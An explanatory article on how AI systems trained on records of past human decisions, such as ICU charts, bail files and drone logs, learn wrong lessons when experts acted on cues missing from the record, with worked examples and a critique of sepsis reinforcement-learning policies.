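# Decisions that depend on information the AI system never observes

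## What a record of decisions contains and what it leaves out

Many AI systems learn to make decisions from records of past human decisions, such as hospital charts that list treatments and deaths, court files with bail rulings, or logs of human operators steering a robot arm. Such a record usually contains some facts about each case, the action somebody took and, often, what happened afterwards. It seldom contains everything the person took into account. A doctor sees the patient as well as the chart, and a judge sees the defendant. A system trained on the record alone is missing part of the reason for each decision, so it can learn the wrong lesson. Statisticians have worked for decades on one version of this problem, called unobserved confounding. Researchers who build learning systems have since encountered it too, along with some related problems.

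### A patient who looks exhausted

A man with pneumonia is in intensive care, breathing oxygen through a mask. His chart shows his age, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen level. A doctor sees him hunched forward, his neck muscles straining with every breath, answering in single words. She judges that he is tiring and will not survive the night with only a mask, so she sedates him, passes a tube into his windpipe and connects him to a machine that breathes for him (invasive ventilation). His chart now records the tube but not how he looked. The man in the next room has the same numbers but seems comfortable, so he keeps his mask.

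X is the recorded context, which is everything about a case that is in the system's training data. In this case, it is the numbers in the chart. A is the action, to ventilate or not. Y is the outcome, such as whether the patient dies within 28 days. U is the hidden cue, a fact that the expert perceived and used when deciding but that is absent from X. Here, it is that the man looked exhausted. Lowercase letters stand for particular values, so x is one chart.

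Doctors decide whether to intubate a patient partly from signs they observe at the bedside. A trial protocol, *Awake prone positioning in nonintubated spontaneous breathing ICU patients*, leaves the decision to clinical judgement and lists evidence of exhaustion among the reasons to intubate, such as a marked increase in the use of the accessory muscles that help with laboured breathing. In *Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles*, Laghi, Shaikh and Caccani (2024) argue that physicians may be unable to put their reasons into words, and that an experienced doctor assesses a patient very differently at the bedside than when a junior colleague describes the patient over the telephone. They base this on clinical experience and don't measure the difference, but a database holds much less information about a patient than a telephone call conveys.

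Zhang, Mosier and Subbian (2025), in *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?*, report 35 hours of direct observation of nine intensive care teams in one American hospital system. Junior doctors sometimes could not work out from the electronic record why a patient was on a particular kind of breathing support, and senior doctors had the same trouble with newly arrived patients. The observer never saw anyone use the record inside a patient's room. The evidence is limited to one observer in one hospital system, but the people who could not reconstruct the decision were trained colleagues who had the full record open.

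A learning system generally gets less than that. Mellado-Artigas, Borrat and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of immediate initiation of invasive ventilation on mortality*, estimated each patient's hourly chance of ventilation from a public database of intensive care stays in Boston. Their inputs were:

- age, other illnesses, the admitting unit and the time since the patient first qualified for the study
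- the oxygen supplied, and the blood's oxygen saturation relative to it
- breathing rate
- level of consciousness
- the use of drugs that raise blood pressure

They could not use chest X-rays, which the senior doctors in the study by Zhang and colleagues always asked to see. So X can contain much less than the chart.

Which information is hidden also depends on the database. For *Oxygenation thresholds for invasive ventilation in hypoxemic respiratory failure*, Yarnell, Angriman and colleagues (2023) used the same Boston records, which have a variable for abnormal work of breathing, and Amsterdam records, which do not. Laboured breathing therefore belongs to X in the Boston data and to U in the Amsterdam data. The researchers warn that even the Boston data lack the "nuanced respiratory assessment" that the decision draws on. A registry study of very preterm infants in Kazakhstan, *Perinatal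 and Early Respiratory Factors Associated with Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, also lacked information on respiratory effort, and its researchers could not reconstruct why doctors had moved particular babies to a ventilator.

Records also omit relevant information outside emergencies. According to *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025), many decisions about statins, which are cholesterol drugs, depend on factors missing from the medical record. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) adds the examples of bail and parole rulings, venture capital investments, and automated systems at technology firms, whose choices can depend on features that nobody logs. Better record-keeping would help, but recording every relevant variable can be expensive or impossible, according to *Transportable Offline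 Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026).

### Copying, optimising and inferring goals

The simplest way to use a record is to copy the decisions in it. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the expert's recorded action from the recorded context, and the system then acts on the prediction. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this as ordinary supervised learning, with the context as the input and the action as the label. The result is a policy, π(a | x), which gives the probability of each action a in each situation x. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log π(a | x) over the record. With enough data and a flexible enough model, π(a | x) approaches P(a | x), the share of cases with chart x in which the experts chose a. Training doesn't use outcomes, so nobody has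 to define a good result. That is much of the appeal in robotics, where, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, a demonstration can capture things that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But the method assumes that the demonstrations reveal the correct action for each state. That assumption fails for the two men with the same chart, because one recorded state has two correct actions.

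Reinforcement learning uses outcomes, usually through trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of methods that raises the probability of actions that led to high total rewards. Experimenting like this on patients in intensive care would be unacceptable, so offline reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best outcomes using only past data, without trying any actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the danger to patients, students and customers as the reason for this approach.

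The difficulty is to say how well a policy would have done when the data come from a different one. This is off-policy evaluation, and its basic tool is importance weighting. Suppose doctors ventilated a quarter of the patients with a certain chart, and the new policy would ventilate all of them. Each ventilated patient with that chart then counts four times, once for himself and three times for patients who kept their masks, and the patients with masks count zero. In general, with π₀ for the doctors' own policy and yᵢ = 1 for a death, the estimated death rate under a new policy π is

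V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · yᵢ

The doctors must sometimes have taken the actions that the new policy favours, because otherwise there are no such patients to count four times. The quarter of patients who were ventilated must also be representative of the other three quarters, and the formula can match the two groups only on x. When a patient needs a series of decisions, the formula multiplies the weights across steps, and Jiang and Xie show that the amount of data this estimator needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so much of the field uses other estimators.

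Once a system has estimated how well each policy would perform, it can pick the one with the highest estimate, or it can first lower each estimate to account for uncertainty, an option that *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) calls pessimistic. A penalty for scarce data shrinks as the data grow, but it does not correct for a variable that was never recorded.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behaviour by searching for a reward function under which the recorded actions make sense. If a doctor accepts the dangers of a breathing tube for some patients and refuses them for others, her choices are evidence of how she weighs a death against, say, weeks of muscle weakness after ventilation. A system can then plan with the inferred goals and may improve on the person it learned from. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement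 Learning*, study when knowledge about the form of the reward allows this. Behaviour alone never determines the goals, because any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero. Every such method therefore has to add assumptions. A common assumption is that the expert knew what is in the record and nothing else, and when this is false, the system can infer the wrong goals.

### Seeing an outcome and causing one

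Among the 3,357 Boston patients in the study by Yarnell and colleagues, 34.5% of those who received invasive ventilation died, compared with 17.7% of those who did not. Doctors ventilate the patients who seem sickest, so we can't conclude from these figures that ventilation doubles the risk of death.

A record of past decisions, taken at face value, gives only P(y | x, a), the probability of outcome y among people with chart x who in fact got action a. Anyone choosing a treatment needs P(y | x, do(a)), the probability of y if doctors gave action a to everyone with chart x, whatever they would otherwise have chosen. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Bareinboim and colleagues describe the contrast as one between seeing and doing. A driver who wonders whether braking hard would avoid an accident is likewise asking about doing.

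If exhaustion is the only relevant thing missing from the chart, the gap between the two is easy to write down:

P(y | x, a) = Σᵤ P(y | x, a, u) · P(u | x, a)

P(y | x, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, a, u) · P(u | x)

Both lines average the same two death rates, one for exhausted patients and one for comfortable patients, but they weight them differently. The first line uses the share of exhausted patients among those with that chart who got the action, and the second uses their share among everyone with that chart. If doctors pick out exhausted patients for the ventilator, the first share is larger.

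The error in recorded averages can go in either direction, and it can even make the worse option look better. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe a drug that looks weak because doctors prescribed it to sicker people, and another that looks good for everybody because doctors gave it only to those who would benefit most.

The two probabilities, P(y | x, do(a)) and P(y | x, a), are equal if, among cases with the same recorded context, the choice of action is unrelated to how each case would turn out under each action. This assumption is called unconfoundedness. In symbols, if Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under action a, then A is independent of Y(a) given X, for every a. A randomised trial satisfies the assumption by assigning treatment at random. In an ordinary hospital record, it fails if doctors respond to something that isn't on the chart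 but is also related to survival. Such an unrecorded variable is called a hidden confounder. For a sequence of decisions, the corresponding condition has to hold at every step. Namkoong and colleagues call this condition sequential ignorability. They complain that researchers often leave it unstated, and think it almost always fails when nobody knows the rule behind the past decisions.

The assumption is also called ignorability, conditional exogeneity, or selection on observables. Kallus and Zhou call it "fundamentally unverifiable" because each patient has only one observed outcome. The record can show whether the man with the tube lived or died, but not what would have happened had he kept the mask.

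Information missing from a record can greatly affect the conclusions drawn from it. Yarnell and colleagues adjusted for the recorded differences between patients and then compared rules for when to ventilate. In the Boston data, the rule that ventilated at the mildest oxygen shortage had the lowest predicted death rate, 22.2%, against 25.8% for the rule that waited longest. In the Amsterdam data the order was reversed, with 14.6% for the early rule and 12.7% for the late one. They suggest that the Amsterdam patients were less ill and had less to gain from a ventilator, which is plausible, but they also note that the Amsterdam analysis had fewer recorded confounders to adjust for. We cannot tell from the published comparison how much of the disagreement comes from each.

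### A thousand identical charts

Real data never include the hidden variable, so this example uses invented numbers for a case where everything is known. A hospital has 1,000 patients with identical charts, so they all have the same X. Half of them struggle to breathe (U = 1) and half do not (U = 0), and doctors can see which patients are struggling. The treatment is ventilation.

| Group | Patients | Share the doctors treat | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
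|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly struggling (U = 1) | 500 | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Not struggling (U = 0) | 500 | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Treatment helps the first group and harms the second, and the doctors mostly choose correctly. Whether a patient is struggling to breathe is the only hidden factor that matters, so within each row the doctors' choice is unrelated to how a patient would fare. The 30% death rate among the struggling patients they treated is therefore also the rate they would see if they treated all 500.

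An analyst who received this hospital's data would see 1,000 identical charts, a column of actions and a column of deaths. Nothing in the data would show that there are two kinds of patient. What can a system safely learn from such a record without U, and how would anyone know that U is missing?

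## Kinds of missing information

What a system can safely learn from an incomplete record depends on what is missing. In the hospital with a thousand identical charts, the doctors could see who was struggling to breathe, but nobody wrote it down. Records can also lack disturbances the doctors never noticed, treatments patients received, or the purpose behind a decision. More facts about each patient would fill only some of these gaps.

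### Cues that the expert saw

The expert chooses an action a = π_E(x, u), where π_E is the expert's policy, x is the chart and u is a hidden cue. For at least some charts, the expert would have acted differently if u had been different, so a fact that a doctor noticed and ignored is not a hidden cue.

The classic example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it. Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would put his chance of going near zero, while a formula with no input for broken legs still gives 90%. That figure may be right for Fridays in general, since it already includes any Fridays when he couldn't walk, but it is wrong for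 this one.

Meehl accepted that experts can notice relevant facts missing from a formula's data. But he insisted on judging experts and formulas alike by how often their predictions were right, and by that measure formulas have usually done at least as well. People still make most high-stakes predictions, and *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) offers this missing information as one explanation, using emergency-room triage as its example.

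A broken leg that a doctor mentions in a typed note is harder to classify, because whether the cue is hidden depends on what software can read. Recht points out that Meehl still described character recognition as barely functional in 1986, whereas language models can now process health records. A cue can therefore move from U to X without anyone writing down anything new.

### Disturbances that nobody saw

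Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, divide hidden variables by whether the expert could see them. An expert-observable confounder influences the expert's decisions, but the learner has no access to it. An expert-unobservable confounder is hidden from both, and it disturbs both the recorded actions and the situations in which they occur. Their example is an airline whose staff set profit margins. The staff know about holidays and events that are missing from the data. Ticket prices also move with operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margin. The recorded action at time t is

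a_t = π_E(s_t, uᵒ_t) + uᵉ_t

where s_t is the recorded state, uᵒ_t is what only the expert saw (the holidays) and uᵉ_t is the disturbance (the costs), which averages zero.

A lasting, unrecorded disturbance can mislead a system that learns from logs, even if the disturbance averages zero. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot trying to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wind pushes the drone one metre to the right of its line. The pilot steers half a metre back, but the wind pushes the drone another metre to the right. The log now shows a drone that was one metre to the right and moved a further half metre to the right. Wind from the other side produces the same pattern to the left. A system that copies the log learns to steer away from the line, the opposite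 of what the pilot did. If each gust were unrelated to the one before, the gusts would average out and the log would show the pilot's correction.

A learner should try to filter out a disturbance and to infer a hidden cue, because the expert had good reason to use the cue. Doing only one of these may not help. When Shao and colleagues simulated the airline, a learner that used the history of states and actions but did nothing about the cost noise scored close to a random policy.

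Some variables are hard to place. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) gives a driver's mood and the weather as examples of unobserved confounders. Rain that the driver sees and slows down for is a hidden cue if the car doesn't log it. Mood also changes how people drive, and drivers may be well aware of it, but it fits better with the disturbances because a system learning to drive should not reproduce the effects of a driver's bad temper. A variable counts as a hidden cue if it gave the expert a reason for the action, not just because the expert could perceive it.

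An example in Shao's *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025) seems misclassified by the same test. A hazard on the road makes a driver brake, which switches on a brake light on the dashboard, and a system trained on the recordings may learn to brake whenever the light is on. Shao classifies the hazard as a disturbance, but the driver brakes because she sees it, so it is a hidden cue if the car's camera missed it and part of X if the camera caught it. Swamy and colleagues, following an earlier critique, note that nothing was hidden in a prominent study of such errors, because the learner observed everything that had influenced the expert.

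### Actions missing from the record

In other cases the record describes the patient well but leaves out an action that affected the outcome. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a project in the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One system produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions could have sent home people who badly needed treatment.

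Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky and chose logistic regression, a simpler method. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the error and correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks for asthma as well, but they worried about similar patterns that they couldn't see. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the project, and it found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that faster and more aggressive care explains these results too.

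Asthma was one of 46 recorded features, along with laboratory results and X-ray findings, but none of the 46 described the treatment that followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthmatics with pneumonia die 25% of the time at home and 8% of the time in intensive care. If nearly all of them go to intensive care, their recorded death rate is about 8%, which is below the 11% for all patients in the real data. The 8% is a good estimate of P(y | x), the risk under the usual care. But the hospital needed P(y | x, do(send home)), the risk if the patient is sent home, and a longer list of symptoms would not have supplied it.

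Patients' actions can also go unrecorded. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If the doctor asks when the symptoms began and lets the answer guide treatment, seeking care early is both an unrecorded action and a hidden cue.

The problem also arises outside medicine. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies child abuse hotlines, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The social worker's visit may itself make the child safer, so a model trained on what happened after visits may underestimate the danger the child would have faced without one.

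### Aims missing from the record

An unrecorded aim is something the expert was trying to achieve that the recorded outcome doesn't measure. Call workers at child welfare hotlines want to know whether a child is at risk. The models that agencies have deployed predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home, because that is what the data contain. Many children at risk need help other than removal. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that call workers treated as high risk and that a model trained on removals did not. Someone who looked only at removals would count these as mistakes by the workers. Some may be mistakes, because experts who agree with each other can share a false belief or a prejudice, and the researchers acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule this out.

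An unrecorded aim is easy to confuse with a hidden cue. A judge might grant bail to a mother of three even though a model predicts that the mother will reoffend. If the court file doesn't mention the children, they are a hidden cue, and the judge's concern for them is an unrecorded aim. Adding the children to the file removes the hidden cue, but a system built only to minimise reoffending would still recommend jail. When a system has every fact that the judge had and its recommendation still differs from hers, she may have made a mistake or she may have had a different aim, and the rulings and reoffending figures don't show which.

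### Problems that look similar

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face, for example, without being able to explain how. Such tacit knowledge concerns the rule a person applies, and the input to that rule may still be recorded. A radiologist may be unable to say what makes a shadow look malignant, but a system that has the images can learn from enough examples. In the broken leg case, anybody could state the reason, but it isn't in the data. Meehl, according to Recht, similarly separated the kind of data from the way of combining them, and he assumed that the clinician and the formula had the same data. The case of the exhausted pneumonia patient involves both problems, because the doctor may struggle to describe what she saw and the chart doesn't record it.

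Random noise in judgement can also be mistaken for a hidden cue. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that generally finds low consistency among experts judging similar cases. In the hospital with identical charts, the doctors treat 500 of the 1,000 patients, about as many as a coin toss would select. But a coin toss is unrelated to how each patient would fare, so it satisfies unconfoundedness and makes treatments easier to compare. This noise also differs from the wind in the drone example, which affected one action after another.

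Sometimes a variable is in the training data but unavailable when the system runs. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, give the example of a hotline that records its calls but whose software can't analyse speech in real time. In another example, a university wants a simple tool based on grades, so it leaves out what students told their advisers in meetings. Developers commonly delete such variables before training, and this can bias the predictions. Coston and colleagues propose to use them first and average over them afterwards. With Z for the variable available only in training, the expected outcome under action a is

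E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[ E[Y | X, Z, A = a] | X = x ]

The inner step predicts the outcome from everything in the training data, including Z, and the outer step averages those predictions over past cases with the same X. The method works only if X and Z together contain every confounder. It can't be used for a truly hidden cue, because nobody has the data for the inner step.

A change in the population is a separate problem. A system trained in one hospital can fail among the sicker patients of another even if its records were complete, and a hidden cue can mislead a system even when its patients stay the same. The two problems can also occur together, as in the robot maze that Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulate in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. The expert knows which way the four-legged robot is facing, while the learner has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. In the demonstrations,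 compass readings are correlated with certain turns. When the wind changes, a learner that relies on the compass turns into walls, and on a large maze the standard methods almost never reached the goal. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, allow for a new population in which some variables are also unmeasured, but they must assume that the variables still available explain every systematic difference in outcomes between the two populations.

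### If cameras recorded everything

If hospitals, courts and universities installed cameras and microphones everywhere and kept all the footage, an AI system could have access to many cues that are now hidden from it, such as the patient's hunched posture, Glotz's plaster cast and the student's remarks to an adviser. It would still lack what a doctor feels when she presses on an abdomen and anything she remembers from before the cameras arrived. The system would also have to process the footage in time to use it, which the hotline's software could not do with its calls.

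If all patient care were filmed, almost no actions would go unrecorded. The footage would show asthmatics going to intensive care, but not how they would have fared at home, because few of them went home. Caruana notes that collecting the missing data would be unethical.

Only some information about disturbances would be missing. A camera might record trees bending in the wind, but not an airline's fuel bill. It would also show where a drone went but not where its pilot meant it to go, although a sensor on the control stick could distinguish the two.

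Even with more recording, people's aims would mostly remain unobserved. A microphone could pick up a judge's explanation of her ruling, which is useful evidence of her aims, but people give incomplete and sometimes insincere reasons, and the same ruling can serve several purposes.

### When a missing cue does harm

A cue that has no bearing on the outcome isn't a hidden confounder. Suppose a doctor chooses between two antibiotics according to which one the ward has in stock. The system doesn't see the stock, but the comparison between the drugs stays fair if the stock is unrelated to how patients would respond to either one. For a system that copies decisions, the outcome has to include everything the expert cared about. Whether a defendant has children at home may be unrelated to reoffending but still matter greatly to what the judge was trying to do.

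Can the cue be inferred from what is recorded? Shao and colleagues prove that the performance lost by their copying method is at most

T² (cεν + 2δ)

where T is the number of steps, the first term covers learning error and disturbances, and δ measures how far the recorded history falls short of revealing the cue. If the history reveals it completely, δ is zero and the cue adds nothing to the bound. The result assumes that disturbances simply add to the action and become unrelated after a known number of steps, and the researchers say that the method isn't suitable everywhere, especially in healthcare.

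Even a single chart can contain a trace of something a doctor saw but didn't write down. In the pneumonia data, most patients have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test, because the dataset uses zero for values that nobody measured or that staff assumed were normal. Caruana and colleagues' model predicted a lower risk for these patients, and the researchers infer that doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. The thousand identical charts contain no such trace, although the patients among them who struggle to breathe are much more likely to die.

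## When the missing cue also affects the outcome

The doctors in the hospital with a thousand identical charts ventilated 500 patients. Of these, 450 were visibly struggling to breathe, and 135 of them (30%) died. The other 50 were not struggling, and 5 of them (10%) died, for a total of 140 deaths. The 500 untreated patients included 50 who were struggling, of whom 25 died, and 450 who were not, of whom 22.5 died on average. In the record, therefore, 28% of ventilated patients died, compared with 9.5% of untreated patients.

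A system that relies on these figures will ventilate nobody and predict a 9.5% death rate, about half the 18.75% under the doctors' care. The actual death rate would be 27.5%, because half of the 500 struggling patients would die, along with 25 of the others.

| Policy | Death rate expected from the record | True death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 9.5% | 27.5% |
| Treat everybody | 28% | 20% |
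| Leave it to the doctors | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| Treat only those who are struggling | no estimate possible | 17.5% |

The record ranks the first two policies in the wrong order. A system that has only the chart can't follow the last policy, so its best option is to treat everybody, which is still slightly worse than leaving the decision to the doctors.

### Why the estimate is wrong

The 9.5% death rate is correct for the untreated patients, but the system is wrong to apply it to the patients whom the doctors ventilated. Importance weighting counts each untreated patient twice, because the doctors ventilated half of the people with this chart, and so gives 2 × 47.5 = 95 deaths per 1,000. But nine in ten of the ventilated patients were struggling to breathe, compared with one in ten of the untreated patients who stand in for them.

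If somebody had recorded who was struggling, the same deaths would have given the right answer. The doctors left one in ten struggling patients untreated, so each of those would count ten times. They left nine in ten of the others untreated, so each of those would count 1.11 times. The total is then 25 × 10 + 22.5 × 1.11 = 275 deaths per 1,000. In the notation used earlier, the system needs the second of these sums and computes the first:

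P(death | x, untreated) = 0.50 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.095

P(death | x, do(untreated)) = 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.275

More charts of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. The true death rate without ventilation is 27.5%, but a 95% confidence interval from these charts runs from about 7% to 12% with 1,000 patients and from 9.4% to 9.6% with a million.

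A better analysis of the same columns can't help either. Imagine a second hospital where the patients are all alike, the doctors decide by tossing a coin, and the ventilators are so badly maintained that 28% of ventilated patients die, against 9.5% of the rest. The two hospitals would produce the same record. Treating nobody is the best policy in the second hospital and worse than treating everybody in the first, so any method that uses only the record must be wrong about one of them. A randomised trial would distinguish the two hospitals. In the first, it would put equal shares of struggling patients in each group, and the death rates would be about 20% with ventilation and 27.5% without.

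### Many decisions in a row

Patients in intensive care need new decisions every few hours, and a hidden cue can influence every one of those decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show how quickly the error can build up, using a small example in which a hidden coin toss determines the outcome and the actions have no effect.

The example is easier to follow with a useless tonic in it. Half of the patients have a strong constitution and will recover, and the other half will not. Doctors can see which is which, but they don't write it down. Every day they give the tonic to a strong patient with probability 2/3 and to a weak one with probability 1/3. After one day, a patient who got the tonic is twice as likely to be strong as weak. After two days of tonic he is four times as likely to be strong, and after T days 2ᵀ times. Off-policy evaluation attributes the recoveries of these patients to the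 tonic, however many patients there are in the data:

| Days of decisions | Estimated recovery, tonic every day | Estimated recovery, never any tonic | Truth for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

Namkoong and colleagues measure the strength of the hidden influence with a sensitivity parameter, Γ, which caps the ratio between the odds of treatment for two patients with the same records. Here the odds are 2 to 1 for strong patients and 1 to 2 for weak ones, so Γ is 4. In general, the always-treated patients are Γ^(T/2) times as likely to be strong as weak. If Γ is only 1.2, doctors give the tonic to 52% of strong patients and 48% of weak ones, a preference that hardly anyone on a ward would notice. Yet after 20 decisions, the always-treated patients are six times as likely to be strong as weak, and after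 120 decisions, one for every hour of a five-day stay, they are more than 50,000 times as likely.

The percentages in the table can't exceed 100, which limits the error, but some estimators have no such limit. Suppose an analyst infers the doctors' policy from each day's recorded state alone. The state contains no information, so the tonic appears to be given by a fair coin toss every day, and the analyst gives a patient with ten days of tonic a weight of 2¹⁰. The estimated recovery rate is ½ × (4/3)¹⁰, or about 890%. Weighted importance sampling, which rescales the weights so that they add up to one, lowers the estimate to 99.9%, but it is still wrong.

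The example is extreme in that a single hidden fact pushes every decision the same way. But frailty or an undiagnosed illness can easily last a whole hospital stay.

The problem is more manageable if only one decision is confounded. The weights multiply across decisions, so a patient's weight can then be wrong by at most a factor of Γ, however long the stay. Namkoong and colleagues think a single confounded decision is realistic for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A patient who arrives at an emergency department often has no history in the hospital's system. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics, and it also makes death more likely. The researchers assume that after this first decision, a well-trained team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

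It also helps if the confounded decision comes early, because the analysis then has little earlier history to take into account. Their method finds the worst case that the data allow by fitting one model for each action available at the confounded step. They tested it on a sepsis simulator built by Oberst and Sontag in 2019, which has 1,440 patient states and three treatments that can each be on or off, so eight models were enough. Handling every possible sequence of treatments separately would require 8⁵ = 32,768 models for a five-step stay. In the simulated data, with a true Γ of 5, the worst-case bounds still showed that giving antibiotics on arrival was better than withholding them.

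The assumption that only one decision is confounded has less support. For the antibiotics, the researchers cite a private conversation with one emergency physician. One of the other two treatments in the simulator is mechanical ventilation, which doctors decide on partly from how a patient looks, often long after arrival. So the assumption fits a comparison of first antibiotic doses better than it fits sepsis care as a whole.

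### Simulators learned from records

Some systems use the record to build a simulator, which predicts how a patient's condition will change after each action, and then search the simulator for a good plan. This is model-based reinforcement learning. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, work out what such a simulator contains when the experts acted on something unrecorded. With x′ for the next recorded state, a simulator trained on the record learns

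P(x′ | x, a) = Σᵤ P(x′ | x, a, u) · P(u | x, a)

The last factor causes the error, as it did with the recorded death rates, because it depends on which patients the experts chose for action a. In the hospital with identical charts, 90% of the simulator's ventilated patients are struggling, compared with 10% of its untreated patients. Choosing not to ventilate a simulated patient therefore makes him less likely to be struggling before any treatment could have had an effect. On a real ward, half the patients would be struggling whichever action a policy based only on the chart chose.

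This kind of simulator partly reflects how the doctors make decisions. If a new team made different choices for the same patients, the resulting data would produce a different simulator, even though nothing about the patients' lungs had changed. The errors also persist through a long plan. A real patient who is struggling on Monday may well be struggling on Tuesday, but the simulator in effect redraws the hidden cue at every step, using only the current chart and action. A plan that withholds the ventilator day after day therefore looks safe, because each simulated day starts with a patient who is probably comfortable. Planning searches for the actions with the best predicted results, so it tends to select those for which the mix of hidden patient states makes the predictions most overoptimistic.

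Venkatesh and Malikopoulos propose a partial repair. They correct the expected reward using recorded variables that contain information about the hidden cue, provided this information is enough to distinguish the cue's possible values. They keep the averaged model of how patients' states change, so this part of the simulator still reflects what the experts chose.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

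Sepsis has become the main medical test case for offline reinforcement learning, helped by large public databases of intensive care stays. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The best-known system is the AI Clinician, published by Komorowski and colleagues in 2018 and summarised by Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. It used 48 clinical variables from 96,156 patients in two databases, and its policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave and more vasopressor, started earlier. The policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's recommendations.

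A harmful policy can also produce that last finding, so the finding isn't independent support. In the hospital with identical charts, 9.5% of patients whose care matched "treat nobody" died, compared with 28% of those whose care did not.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reports that Komorowski's team grouped patients into states in 500 different ways, learned a policy from each, and chose the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound on its estimated value. This guards against choosing a policy that looks good by luck in a limited sample, but it can't detect a bias that would remain with unlimited data.

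*How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) describes how Jeter and colleagues criticized the recommendations in 2019. They argued that severely ill patients often die whatever doctors do, so the usual treatments for them have consistently poor results in the data. Unusual treatments have few cases, so a few lucky survivors can make one of them look excellent. A system that looks for the highest value may then recommend something dangerous for the sickest patients. This argument doesn't require a hidden cue, since the system may have accurate data on how ill these patients are and still have too few cases to judge a rare treatment.

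An earlier sepsis policy, by Raghu and colleagues in 2017, had a similar fault. It recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. Its developers blamed the small number of severe cases, but Gottesman and colleagues, as cited by Riachi and colleagues, blamed the pattern of treatments and rewards in those cases. Doctors nearly always treated severe sepsis aggressively, and the reward function penalised high organ failure scores, so aggressive treatment always appeared with low rewards. The data included no untreated, severely ill patients from whom the system could have learned that withholding treatment was worse. The policy's bad advice is well documented, but it doesn't show the effect of a hidden cue, because the organ failure score was in the record.

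Park and colleagues then asked whether the databases contain a usable signal about treatment. They trained 81 models on 33,779 patients to predict how severity would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models received the doses of fluid and vasopressor that doctors gave in the meantime, and others did not. The doses barely improved the predictions, and models trained with them did about equally well when the researchers replaced the real doses with zeros or randomly shuffled doses. Yet doctors' doses were hard to predict from the recorded state, so doctors were not all treating patients in similar recorded states the same way.

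The researchers suggest that unobserved differences between patients, or chance, may affect the outcomes more than the doses do. They also concede that a better model might have found an effect. The experiment doesn't demonstrate confounding, but if the real doses and shuffled ones predict the next 18 hours about equally well, it is unclear what the learned sepsis policies are optimising.

### When the system discards the cue

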